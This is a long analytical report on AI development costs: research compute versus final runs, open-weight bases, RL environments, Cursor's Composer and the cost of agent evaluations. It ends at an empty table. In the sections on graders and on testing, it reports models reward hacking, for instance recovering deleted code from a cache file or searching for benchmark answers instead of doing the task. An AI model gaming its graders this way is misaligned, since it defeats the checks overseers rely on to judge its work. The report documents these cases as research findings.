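That evidence comes from *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), an Epoch AI study that compares what each of three developers spent on research compute with the estimated cost of the final runs of its released models. The last three rows of the table follow from the first two.

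| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | $5 billion (2024) | $141 million (Oct 2024–Sept 2025) | $216 million (July 2024–June 2025) |
| Share spent on final runs | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Final runs | $480 million | $32 million | $27 million |
| Everything else | $4.5 billion | $109 million | $189 million |
| Spending on everything else per $1 of final run | $9.40 | $3.40 | $7.10 |

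"Everything else" covers experiments at various scales, synthetic data (training examples that other models write), basic research and models that the company never released.

The totals for MiniMax and Z.ai come from the prospectuses they published before listing in Hong Kong in January 2026. OpenAI's total is less certain. It is based on documents shown to investors in September 2024, which listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute. The $1 billion was an annual charge for a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the research cost $2 billion and the total $5 billion. If the period were four years, the total would be $7 billion and the share of final runs about 7%.

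OpenAI's audited accounts are a partial check on estimates of its compute spending. *OpenAI's Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (The Energy Mag, 2026) recounts that they became public through the journalist Ed Zitron and the Financial Times. TechSpot gives total research and development spending of $7.81 billion for 2024, which is enough to include $5 billion of compute but doesn't prove that it did. For 2025, the accounts show $10.59 billion of research and development spending going to Microsoft, OpenAI's main cloud supplier, fairly close to the projected $9 billion.

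To price the Chinese companies' final runs, Denain and Wu start from each model's estimated FLOP count:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that training actually achieves. The chip is normally Nvidia's H800, which has a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs about 11.2 million chip-hours and costs about $22 million. The same run costs $56 million at 15% utilisation and $3 per chip-hour, and $12 million at 35% and $1.50.

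Outsiders don't know the true values, so the study draws them at random 50,000 times (a Monte Carlo simulation) and reports the spread of the results. Each draw applies one utilisation rate and one price to all the models, on the reasoning that these depend mostly on the market and the period. The published study gives two utilisation ranges for reinforcement learning, 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix. The lower range would make reinforcement learning more expensive and raise the share of final runs.

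MiniMax's share depends heavily on one model, the video generator Hailuo 02, whose final training run may have cost anything from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share drops to 12.2% (90% interval 6.4% to 23.5%), but that is too low because the total still includes whatever MiniMax spent on video research. Hailuo brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue in 2025. If it also took a third of the research compute, the share for the other models would be about 18%.

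By contrast, the 12.3% share for Z.ai's final runs is probably too high, because its reported total covers only fees paid to outside compute providers and leaves out the hardware it owns.

The study also measures spending, and a dollar buys less computation during experiments because chips sit idle more often while people debug or wait for the next job. If final runs took 10% of spending but used their chips twice as efficiently as experiments, they would account for about 18% of the operations. None of these corrections brings final runs near half of the total, but with three companies and such wide margins of error, the ranking of the companies means little.

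### What a follower could skip

A follower that knew everything OpenAI had learned by the end of 2024 could get the same models for a tenth of the price. It would pay about $0.5 billion for the final runs and skip the other $4.5 billion of research compute.

The saving shrinks fast when the follower's knowledge is incomplete. If the follower can skip a share k of the other spending, it pays 0.5 + 4.5 × (1 − k) billion dollars. With k at 90% it pays $0.95 billion, nearly double the $0.5 billion it would pay with complete knowledge. With k at 50% it pays $2.75 billion, more than half of what the leader paid.

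MiniMax and Z.ai used 77% and 88% of their research compute on work other than final training runs, a larger share than might be expected of companies that trail the frontier. Neither company explains its budget, but several reasons are plausible. A follower has to generate its own synthetic data, which takes compute but isn't part of the search for a recipe. Frontier developers also keep much of the recipe secret, and what leaks out may need fresh testing on different hardware. The H800, for example, matches the H100's peak speed but has slower memory and slower connections between chips.

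Experiments also reduce the risk that a long pre-training run will fail. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, on the need for tests beforehand: "You want to be sure that you've algorithmically got the right thing". A smaller company has more to lose from a failed run. Hailuo 02, at the study's middle estimate of $18 million, took about 13% of MiniMax's research compute for the year, while GPT-4.5, at $390 million, took about 8% of OpenAI's.

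Denain and Wu test whether catching up is cheap by asking whether followers devote a larger share of their spending to final runs. MiniMax does, and Anthropic has accused it of training on Claude's answers on a large scale. Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. But this test could easily miss real savings, because a follower that trains a smaller model and cuts its experiments in proportion has the same ratio as the leader. Z.ai spent about 4% as much as OpenAI on everything except final runs. Some of that difference must come from knowing what had already worked elsewhere, but it is impossible to say how much, because Z.ai's models were also smaller and less capable.

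Final runs are an even smaller share of a company's total spending. Epoch AI calculates that research compute made up 59% of Z.ai's expenses in the first half of 2025 and 45% of MiniMax's in the first nine months. If we multiply these figures by the shares in the table, ignoring a slight mismatch in dates, final runs took about 7% of Z.ai's total spending and 10% of MiniMax's.

### Starting from somebody else's base model

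A developer can avoid the pre-training bill by downloading an open-weight model and training it further, as Cursor did for its programming assistant. The publisher has already paid for the run and the experiments behind it. The developer also saves the time a run takes, which is three to five months for one like GPT-4.5's. The publisher can't take the model back, and Pilz and colleagues describe releasing a model's parameters as an irreversible spread of its capabilities.

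The choice of models is good and keeps improving. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* concludes that frontier capabilities are likely to become widely available in less than a year, partly because open models that run on a personal computer have followed the frontier closely.

But a developer that downloads a model inherits the publisher's decisions about size, design and training data, and changing them means paying for pre-training. The developer also depends on the publisher's willingness to keep releasing weights. Moonshot, for example, had not yet released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro when the model topped the open-weight group on the Intelligence Index in October 2026.

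How well a free base model substitutes for one's own depends on whether the next improvements come from pre-training or post-training. In 2025, post-training was the cheap way to improve models, so a developer with a modest base model could compete by doing more of it. If the leaders return to much larger pre-training runs, publishers of open models will have to follow or their base models will fall behind. A run of the size guessed on LessWrong would cost roughly $1.3 billion, six times what Z.ai spent on research compute in a year. Z.ai has since raised $4 billion, so it could now pay for such a run, though it would be a very large bet.

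### Cheaper for followers, better for leaders

Even for a developer that trains from scratch, matching last year's capability costs less this year. Pilz and colleagues attribute this to better chips and better algorithms, which increase compute efficiency, the performance a developer gets for each dollar of training compute. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost at least $4.6 million in cloud compute. Two years later, Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the cost.

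Rising efficiency lowers the cost of reaching a given level of performance, so more developers can reach it (the *access effect*). It also raises the performance that a given budget buys, which benefits every developer, including the biggest spender (the *performance effect*).

In image recognition, the compute needed for a given result halved every nine months, a gain of about 2.5 times a year. Combined with chips that improve by 1.4 times a year, this raises efficiency about 3.5 times annually, though the rate for language models may differ. At 3.5 times a year, a $500 million run would cost about $143 million a year later and $41 million after two years. A leader that still spends $500 million a year later would get what $1.75 billion would have bought before.

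The performance gap between the leader and the follower need not close, even as training becomes more efficient. If performance rises by a fixed amount with every doubling of effective compute, and the leader always spends four times as much as the follower, the leader stays two doublings ahead. If effective compute grows 3.5-fold a year, the follower reaches each level of performance about 13 months after the leader.

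Pilz and colleagues' basic model assumes that each developer's spending stays constant, that everyone shares efficiency gains, and that developers use only models they trained themselves. Dropping the first two assumptions tends to widen the gap between developers, since the largest spenders have raised their budgets quickly and keep some of their improvements secret. Dropping the third narrows it, because developers can also use open-weight models. Spending also improves performance less reliably than the model implies. Grok 4's pre-training used more data than that of any earlier model, yet according to Transformer it wasn't clearly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

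The value of a constant gap to the leader depends on the task. Pilz and colleagues point out that some new abilities appear suddenly once a model is large enough, so only the largest spenders have them until costs fall. Other tasks have a ceiling. Software could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, and after that a bigger budget bought almost nothing useful. Followers catch up on such tasks, and the cost of the original run no longer protects the leader. But where customers compete directly with each other, as in financial trading or a lawsuit, a slightly better model can be worth far more than a year-old one that is nearly free.

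## Does post-training let smaller developers in?

A developer that starts from a free base model still has to post-train it to do the work its customers pay for. OpenAI's record shows how much post-training can achieve. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on a single base model, GPT-4o. For 18 months, the gains in its flagship models came from post-training, mainly RL. A smaller company could hope to do the same with another developer's base model, but its chances depend on the resources RL requires.

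### One task, 64 attempts

To train a model on a task such as fixing a bug, the training software gives it a copy of a faulty program and a short description of the problem. The model reads files, edits them and runs commands until it stops. This whole sequence is one attempt, or rollout. The software runs the same task many times, often 64, from a fresh copy each time. The attempts differ because the model picks its words partly by chance. A grader then scores each attempt. For code, the grader is usually a set of automatic tests. For a slide presentation, it may be another model that scores the result against a list of criteria.

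In the last step, the software changes the model. In a common version of the method, it subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and makes the choices in that attempt more or less likely in proportion to the difference. If 4 of the 64 attempts pass and score 1, and the other 60 score 0, the average is 0.0625, so each success gets a weight of +0.94 and each failure −0.06. The software then moves on to other tasks with the slightly changed model.

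If all 64 attempts fail, or all 64 succeed, every difference is zero, and the model learns nothing from the computing power they used. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment startups, younger AI companies and frontier developers for Epoch AI's newsletter. Several said a model should pass a new task at least 2–3% of the time, or once in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested dropping a task when the pass rate reaches about 70%.

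Training on hard tasks therefore takes a lot of compute. At a pass rate of 2%, a group of 64 attempts contains at least one success 73% of the time (1 − 0.98⁶⁴), but a group of 8 does so only 15% of the time. A developer with little compute has to run small groups or pick easier tasks, and a strong model learns less either way.

Pre-training uses text that people have already written, but in RL the model generates its own training material, which takes a lot of inference compute. RL also needs graded tasks, few of which exist ready-made, and engineers who can keep the system running. The founder of one environment startup told Barber and Denain that trailing developers often prefer supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates one good solution to each task, because large RL systems are hard to build.

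### The market for practice tasks

Each task in an RL environment consists of an instruction and a grader. A copy of Excel can serve as the environment for hundreds of tasks, such as summarising revenue by region, whereas a programming environment often has only one.

In January 2026 Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 new companies selling environments, almost all with fewer than 20 employees and one to three customers. Older data firms such as Mercor and Surge, which used to sell mainly human-labelled data, compete with them and can staff a large project quickly. Frontier developers also build environments themselves, to avoid paying a supplier's margin and to keep their training priorities confidential. Confidentiality is a strong motive. When Scale AI's chief executive moved to Meta, several developers mostly stopped buying from Scale so that Meta would not learn what they were asking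 for.

Anthropic buys from more than a dozen suppliers and is often a startup's first customer. Kourabi and Patel think it wants many suppliers so that competition lowers prices. OpenAI uses fewer suppliers but spends more on data overall. Google needs copies of office software less because it owns Docs, Sheets and Gmail, but by January it had made little use of that advantage.

Most of the prices below come from Barber and Denain's interviews. They are individual recollections, so they give an order of magnitude.

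| What the developer buys | Typical price |
|---|---|
| Copy of a simple website | about $20,000 |
| Faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | around $300,000 |
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Supply contract for a quarter | six to seven figures |
| Exclusive rights | 4 to 5 times the non-exclusive price |

The website copies are affordable. OpenAI bought hundreds of them, and 300 at $20,000 each would cost $6 million. That would be a one-time expense, since OpenAI can reuse them for later models. Tasks cost more in total because a developer needs so many. For its V3.2 model, DeepSeek used 24,667 programming tasks taken from GitHub, the main public store of software projects. It could build them from existing code, but in most other fields somebody has to write the tasks, and that many at $1,000 each would cost about $25 million.

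The Information, a technology news outlet, reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on RL environments in the following year. Its actual spending may have been higher or lower. A billion dollars is more than four times what Z.ai spent on research compute in a year, but only about a tenth of Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter of 2026 alone.

Smaller developers can also buy in this market, though not always the same products. Kourabi and Patel report that most of the startups sell under exclusive contracts, and that a rich buyer can pay four or five times the usual price to keep a good environment from its rivals. Other startups sell to several customers, and Prime Intellect runs a public hub for open environments. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* found at least nine American companies selling data to Chinese developers, worth roughly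 half a billion dollars in all, some of it in the form of RL environments. Kourabi and Patel believe such purchases greatly improved Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-4.6, but they offer no measurements.

### Graders that models learn to cheat

A model often gets a high score by exploiting a weakness in the grader instead of doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking. For example, a model that has to fix a bug may look through the project's later versions and copy the repair. The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment, and one founder said it takes "many many iterations" to achieve.

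Cursor's experience shows why the problem grows as models improve. The company creates some of its training tasks by having an agent delete a feature from a working program, and the model must then write the feature again. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (2026) describes a model that found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover part of the deleted code. In another case, the model decompiled a Java file to reconstruct a missing interface. The company caught both with AI agents that monitor training.

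Good tasks are also slow to produce. One founder told Barber and Denain that experts are fairly easy to find, but managing them and checking their work is hard, and some contractors may hand the job to a chatbot. Another founder's company could have sold more tasks if it had been able to make them faster at the required quality. This shortage limits rich developers as well as poor ones, and it gives some advantage to a company whose own staff are experts in the field.

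### What a task costs to use

The price of a task is only part of the bill. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated what a developer spends on compute to train on one. They run Mechanize, a startup that makes programming tasks. Attempts at frontier tasks averaged around 100,000 tokens at the time, and since lengths were growing about fivefold a year, they projected 500,000 within a year. They took the group size of 64 from DeepSeek's R1 model, and the price of $15 per million tokens from what xAI charged for output from Grok 4:

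64 attempts × 500,000 tokens × $15 per million = $480

A developer also uses a task more than once, in experiments and then in the final run. With five uses, which the three authors call conservative, the compute costs $2,400. They conclude that a $100 task is a false economy, because a poor task wastes compute that costs far more. They expected developers to pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. Barber and Denain later heard prices of $200 to $2,000, the top of which is just below that.

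Mechanize profits if developers accept this reasoning, so its assumptions need checking. The projected length has held up, as Cursor wrote in May 2026 that attempts can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. The assumed price is less reliable, because a list price includes a profit margin and exceeds what a developer pays to run its own model. Cursor sells Composer 2.5 at $2.50 per million output tokens, and a faster version "with the same intelligence" at $15. Training can use the slower service, since no customer is waiting. At $2.50, the same 32 million tokens cost $80, and five uses cost $400. But the estimate also leaves out the cost of the computing that updates the model after each round and of the ordinary servers that run the environments.

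On these numbers, a single pass through as many tasks as DeepSeek used would cost between $2 million and $12 million. Z.ai and many startups could have afforded that in 2025.

### How Cursor trained Composer

Cursor was still an independent startup when it released its own model, Composer, in late 2025, and the programming tools it sold ran mostly on other companies' models. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the training of the March 2026 version in more detail than most developers have given about theirs.

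The team tested open-weight models on coding knowledge and speed, and chose Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. It has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only about 32 billion of them for any one token, so it takes relatively little compute to run. The team then continued pre-training it on a large collection of text, mostly code. To check that this helped, they gave a smaller Qwen model from Alibaba three different amounts of the same extra training, then put each version through an identical RL run. The better a version had become at predicting Cursor's own code, the higher it scored after RL, so pre-training still matters to a company that starts from another developer's model.

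Cursor then trained the model with RL in a copy of its own product. Each attempt ran in a separate virtual computer with the tools that customers' agents use, and the system could manage hundreds of thousands of these machines at once. The mix of tasks reflected customers' requests, and the team raised the share of hard tasks as training went on. On long tasks, the model summarized its progress when it ran short of context. The final score also applied to these summaries, so the model learned to keep the important information.

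The team rewarded correct code and penalised slow answers, poor coding style and to-do lists that the model started but left unfinished. The penalty for slowness was sharpest on easy requests, where customers notice every delay. During training the model began writing long chains of reasoning into its code comments, and the team occasionally added new rewards to correct habits like this.

Cursor trained Composer 2 without needing one enormous data centre. It rented the inference from Fireworks AI, which ran it in clusters across the United States and Europe. After each update, Cursor sent out only the changes to the model through ordinary cloud storage, a few gigabytes for a trillion-parameter model. Scattered rented chips can therefore do a large part of RL. The engineering skill required is harder to obtain than the chips. Cursor's engineers wrote their own low-level chip software, and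 found that a faster but less exact way of dividing numbers made training collapse after about a hundred steps.

Bracketed figures in the table come from the model's own developer. The rest come from Cursor, except Claude Opus 4.6's 58.0, which comes from the public Terminal-Bench leaderboard.

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, the starting point | 36.0 | 65.1 (73.0) | 47.3 (50.8) |
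| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 (77.8) | 58.0 (65.4) |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 (75.1) |

Composer 2 scored 25 points higher than Kimi K2.5 on CursorBench and 11 to 14 points higher on Terminal-Bench. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which tests bug fixing in several programming languages, it scored less than a point above the figure Moonshot published for Kimi. Most of the improvement appeared where the test resembled the training. Cursor built CursorBench from its own engineers' work sessions and trained Composer in the same software, an advantage Claude and GPT did not have.

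Cursor reasonably defends its test on the grounds that public benchmarks leak into training data and describe each problem far more fully than a real customer would. The median CursorBench request is 390 characters long and needs 181 changed lines of code, against 7 to 10 lines for two of the SWE-bench tests. Such a test is the right one for a company that wants to know whether a model serves its own customers, but it is poor evidence of general ability.

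### Did only a quarter of the compute come from Kimi?

Cursor didn't mention Kimi when it launched Composer 2, but users soon worked out that the new model was built on Kimi. Moonshot, Kimi's developer, then said in a post reproduced by Willison (2026) that Cursor was using it under an authorised commercial partnership through Fireworks. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said that only about a quarter of the compute spent on the final model went into the base (*Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks*, The Indian Express, 2026).

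Cursor gives no such breakdown in the main text of its technical report, so the claim rests on Robinson's word. If it is right, Cursor used three units of compute for every one Moonshot used. Cursor did publish a chart for Composer 2.5, which starts from the same version of Kimi. According to BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* and Handy AI's *Model Drop*, the chart attributes 85% of the compute to Cursor. BestHub splits the remaining 15% equally between Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5. These figures are compatible with Robinson's claim. If the base took the same amount of compute in both cases, Cursor's own compute rose from 3 units to about 5.7, a factor of 1.9, in roughly two months.

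These shares understate what the free base was worth, because they count only the training that went into the finished model, and Moonshot also had to pay for experiments. For every dollar spent on final training runs, MiniMax and Z.ai spent $3.40 and $7.10 respectively on other research compute. If Moonshot's ratio was between theirs, a base whose final run cost $1 would have cost $4.40 to $8.10 to develop from scratch, more than the $3 of further training that Robinson's figure implies. The comparison is rough, because those ratios cover all of the two companies' research and Cursor also ran its own experiments.

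### From Composer to Grok

Cursor released Composer 2.5 in May 2026 after training it on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor. A single wrong step among hundreds barely affects the final score, so Cursor also inserted a short written hint at the point of the error and trained the model towards what the model would have done with the hint.

Composer 2.5 scored 63 on Artificial Analysis's independent Coding Agent Index, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 67 and GPT-5.5 scored 65, both at very high effort settings and each in its developer's own coding tool. The fast version of Composer 2.5 cost $0.44 per task, while Opus 4.7 cost $4.14. Cursor, which started from a downloaded model, therefore came within four points of the leader at about a ninth of the price.

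By then Cursor had decided that this was not enough. In April it announced a partnership with SpaceX and wrote that it had been "bottlenecked by compute". Composer 1.5 had used over 20 times as much RL as the first Composer, and each increase in compute had produced a more capable model. The partners planned to train a much larger model from scratch on SpaceX's Colossus machines, with 10 times as much total compute, or 10 to 20 times according to The Decoder's later *Cursor announces its own AI model*. SpaceX agreed to buy Cursor for $60 billion in stock. Reuters' *SpaceXAI plans to launch new model with Cursor as soon as Wednesday* also reported that a shortage of computing power had hindered Cursor's growth.

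The joint model, Grok 4.5, appeared in July. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* describes Composer 2.5 as a coding specialist and says the new model was deliberately trained more broadly, on scientific papers and other office and research work as well as trillions of tokens of Cursor data. Cursor left its own benchmark out of the announcement because an old copy of its code had accidentally been included in the training data, giving the model an unfair advantage.

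Grok 4.7 followed later in the year with a larger base model and a longer RL run, weighted towards tasks that take many hours. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* reports uneven results on tests the company chose. Grok 4.7 scores 19.6% on a legal benchmark, against 6.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, but 37.6% against 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests long tasks. It trails even on a version of CursorBench, by 46.3% to 51.8%. With more compute and its own base model, Cursor has built a broader model, but it is still behind Anthropic's at programming, and Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2.

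### A way in for specialists, or another compute race?

Composer is good evidence that a specialist can enter through post-training. In a podcast summarised in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, staff from Cursor and Fireworks argue that a model's parameters have limited capacity, so a model that uses all of it for software engineering can be better at that job for its size. Fireworks sells the infrastructure for such projects and so has a commercial interest in recommending them, but the price and scores of Composer 2.5 support the argument.

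But Cursor was an unusual specialist. It had raised $2.3 billion in a single round in 2025 and reportedly earned over $2 billion a year. It could also turn a popular product into a training environment and draw on records of how people used it. Kourabi and Patel think this is what lets such a company train competitive models. A hospital software company might have the same kind of advantage in its own field, but a startup with no product would have to buy its training environments and data.

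Cursor may also have been lucky in its timing. Kourabi and Patel estimate that Google used less than 5% as much compute on post-training Gemini 2.5 Pro as on pre-training it, and that Alibaba's Qwen team was still using around 5% in January 2026. Cursor put three times its base model's compute into further training, including continued pre-training. A small company can outdo a much larger one in a single field while the larger one puts little compute into post-training, but this gets harder as the leaders scale up their own RL.

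General ability costs more because the developer has to cover many fields. If each field needs as many tasks as DeepSeek used for code, and each task costs $1,000 to buy and $2,400 in compute, one field would cost $84 million. GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, covers 44 occupations, and covering that many fields would cost $3.7 billion. Using Composer's price for compute instead of Grok 4's, the cost would be $35 million per field and $1.5 billion for all 44. The $3.7 billion would take nearly all of the $4 billion that Z.ai raised in its stock sale, while Anthropic spends that much on compute in about five weeks.

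The total depends most on how far skills carry over from one field to another, which the calculation leaves out. If practice in accounting also made a model better at law, a developer could cover 44 occupations with far fewer tasks. The evidence on carry-over is thin. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks don't transfer well to other abilities, and Composer 2 improved most on work similar to its training tasks. Some carry-over must exist, or general models would not handle unfamiliar requests as well as they do.

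Automation could make training tasks cheaper to build. For Grok 4.5, Cursor's engineers specified a problem and how to check the answer, and large groups of AI agents then built and tested the environment. The company claims that some of these environments would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build. This eases the labour shortage, but it favours developers with strong models and spare chips to run the agents, so compute partly replaces skilled labour as the barrier to entry.

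Cursor's choices point towards a compute race, though it may also have sold to SpaceX because the price was very high and because it depended on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell rival coding tools. OpenAI has since planned to end Cursor's access, but postponed the date. In July Cursor promised more models of Composer's size, but by early November its home page, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*, listed only Grok in the models menu. Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that SpaceX renamed the product Grok Build at the end of the month.

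Composer never beat the best general models at their highest settings on the independent index. Its advantage was price, which matters to customers who run thousands of routine tasks a day. A specialist can probably hold such a position as long as publishers keep releasing strong base models and the frontier developers don't offer a small, cheap model that does the same job, but it controls neither condition.

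## Who can afford to measure a frontier model?

Cursor could see that Composer was improving because the company had built a private test from its own engineers' work. Developers use such tests to compare versions of a model and decide which to keep training. They also use test results to persuade buyers, who mostly see a leaderboard position or a table in a launch announcement. Increasingly, developers use results to decide whether a model is safe to release.

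A developer has unlimited access to its own model, so when it evaluates the model to guide training, it mainly lacks private tasks that resemble real work. Buyers want a score that the seller could not have arranged, so it matters to them who wrote the questions and who has seen them. Outsiders judging safety need access to the model before launch, which only its developer can grant. Cost matters in all three cases, but far more for outsiders than for developers.

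### What a reliable score costs

Most older tests ask a model a question and mark the reply. Newer ones test agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested 9 models on 9 agent benchmarks in programming, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each.

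Costs vary widely around that average. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) collects the costs of individual runs on seven of these benchmarks. One pass through all seven costs $790 using the median cost for each benchmark and $7,630 using the highest. Frontier models tend to be at the expensive end because their developers charge more per token.

The $40,000 mostly bought one attempt per task, which gives a noisy measurement. The shortened SWE-bench test in the set has 50 tasks. If a model has an even chance on each, the standard error of its score (the typical distance between one run's score and the long-run average) is √(0.25/50), or about 7 percentage points. Two models 5 points apart could easily swap places on a second run. Eight runs would cut the error to about 2.5 points. They would also raise the cost of the whole sweep to about $320,000, according to Hugging Face's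 *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article from the AI evaluation group EvalEval Coalition.

Repeated runs also show how reliable a model is. The article cites a customer-service benchmark on which an agent's success rate fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when it had to succeed on all eight runs. If the agent had an independent 60% chance of success on every run of every task, it would have passed fewer than 2% of tasks (0.6⁸), so it must have been reliable on some tasks and poor on others, and a customer would want to know which.

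PaperBench, which asks an agent to reproduce 20 research papers from scratch, is one of the most expensive tests to run. Testing OpenAI's o1 costs about $400 per paper, plus $66 for a second model to grade the work. Hugging Face puts one full run at about $9,500. OpenAI, which made the test, also published a version that skips running the code, because many groups could not afford the full one.

Setting up the tests takes skilled work too. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that setting up one benchmark could take a person-week before they wrote common software for it. Running the tests on hundreds of virtual machines cut the time from weeks to hours. They also had to discard a set of runs they had paid for, because the software around the model had leaked answers to it. Some agents searched the internet for the benchmark's answers instead of doing the task, a problem also seen with graders in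 RL environments.

### Why agent tests are hard to shorten

Evaluators have made question-and-answer tests much cheaper. According to Hugging Face, researchers cut the computing needed for HELM, a Stanford collection of such tests, by a factor of 100 to 200 and still ranked the models in nearly the same order. Another group reduced MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. This works because every strong model gets the easy questions right, and a small number of the others account for nearly all the differences between models.

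Agent benchmarks are harder to shrink. They have fewer tasks to begin with, and Terminal-Bench 2.0, with 89, could not be cut a hundredfold. Chance also affects a long attempt more than a short answer, because one early mistake can ruin the rest. And an agent's score depends on its scaffold, the software that manages the model's tools, memory and retries, so a handful of tasks that rank agents correctly in one scaffold may not do so in another.

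Ndzomga proposes keeping only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents passed. The information a task gives about an agent's ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of agents that pass it. This product is 0.25 at a pass rate of 50%, 0.21 at 30% or 70%, and 0.09 at 10%. The rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, which shortens a benchmark by a factor of 1.8 to 3.3. Hugging Face rounds this to 2 to 3.5.

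The shortened tests ranked agents well. Even in the hardest check, which used scaffolds that had played no part in choosing the tasks, the best selection method ordered about 90% of pairs of agents correctly. The tests were much worse at predicting an agent's score on the full benchmark. They explained 90% of the variation in scores in the easiest check, but between 54% and 65% in harder ones.

A developer that only wants to know which of two versions is better can therefore save about half its testing bill, unless the versions are very close in performance, as the wrongly ordered pairs probably were. A safety team can save much less, because it needs to know how capable the model is, not just how it ranks. The method also relies on earlier agents' results. Ndzomga recommends returning to the full benchmark at major jumps in capability, which is when a frontier developer most needs the results.

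Some tests leave no room to save compute because they consist of training models. Evaluating one new model design on The Well, a set of physics and biology datasets, takes 80 training runs of 12 hours each, or 960 H100-hours.

### A bigger budget finds a more capable model

Evaluators usually stop an agent once it has used a set number of tokens. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models, measured how much this limit affects a model's time horizon, the length of task, in a human expert's working time, that the model completes with a given probability (here 80%). On cybersecurity tasks, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon at the frontier from roughly 2 hours to 14, according to *More compute, more capability*.

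The number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in proportion to the time the task would take a person, so a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI has a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with a limit below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 2.5 million would have recorded a failure without knowing whether the model lacked the skill or ran out of tokens.

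Low token limits also make progress look slower. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, AISI had estimated that cyber time horizons were doubling every 4.7 months. With a limit of 50 million, the trend for models from the past year is about 60% steeper. If that correction applied to the whole earlier period, the doubling time would be about 2.9 months.

This seems to conflict with Kapoor and colleagues' finding that higher reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most of their runs. But they changed how long a model thinks at each step, while AISI changed how long it could keep working, and AISI's models are newer. Extra tokens made no difference on one of AISI's tests, a set of health questions where the model gets no signal that it has made a mistake. The gains are largest in code, mathematics and hacking, where an agent can check its own work.

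Generous token limits are expensive. At Claude Fable 5.2's price of $8 per million input tokens, an attempt that uses 2.5 million tokens costs $20 and one that uses 50 million costs $400. One attempt at each of the 78 tasks in AISI's cyber analysis would cost $1,560 at the lower limit and $31,200 at the higher one. These figures are rough because many attempts finish early, providers discount repeated input, and output tokens cost more. But the cost rises with the ability the evaluator wants to detect. AISI estimates that work that would take a person a week uses billions of tokens, which would cost at least $8,000 per attempt at the same price.

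Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (September 2026) describes a test of 68 unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős, with a limit of $300 per attempt at each problem. A full run costs roughly $20,000. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and four other models solved none. Epoch AI then made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, using larger budgets and varied set-ups. These brought the number of solved problems to five and the cost of all attempts, including the official run, to over $220,000. Each successful attempt at the three additional problems cost more than $300, so the official run's limit would have cut it off. The other 63 problems remained unsolved despite the extra spending, and the model tried most of them two to five times.

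METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, says that a score at a fixed budget describes a model well if the score levels off as spending rises. If the score keeps climbing, according to METR, the evaluator has to report the whole curve of score against spending or choose another measure, such as the largest budget at which an agent still does as well as a person given the same money.

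Even with unlimited funds, evaluators would lack enough hard tests. METR quotes AISI as saying it keeps its 2.5-million-token limit because success rates without it are too high to calculate a time horizon. An evaluator that can afford to give models more tokens therefore runs out of difficult private tasks sooner.

### Small change for developers, too much for outsiders

The $320,000 for eight repeats of the agent sweep was 0.0064% of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. MiniMax and Z.ai, with much smaller budgets, could also have easily afforded it. The table compares these sums with all three companies' spending on research compute. Its last row is a hypothetical programme in which a developer tests 150 saved versions of a model during training, each eight times, at $7,630 per test, the total for the most expensive runs on the seven benchmarks.

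| Testing | Cost | Share of OpenAI's research compute | Share of Z.ai's | Share of MiniMax's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
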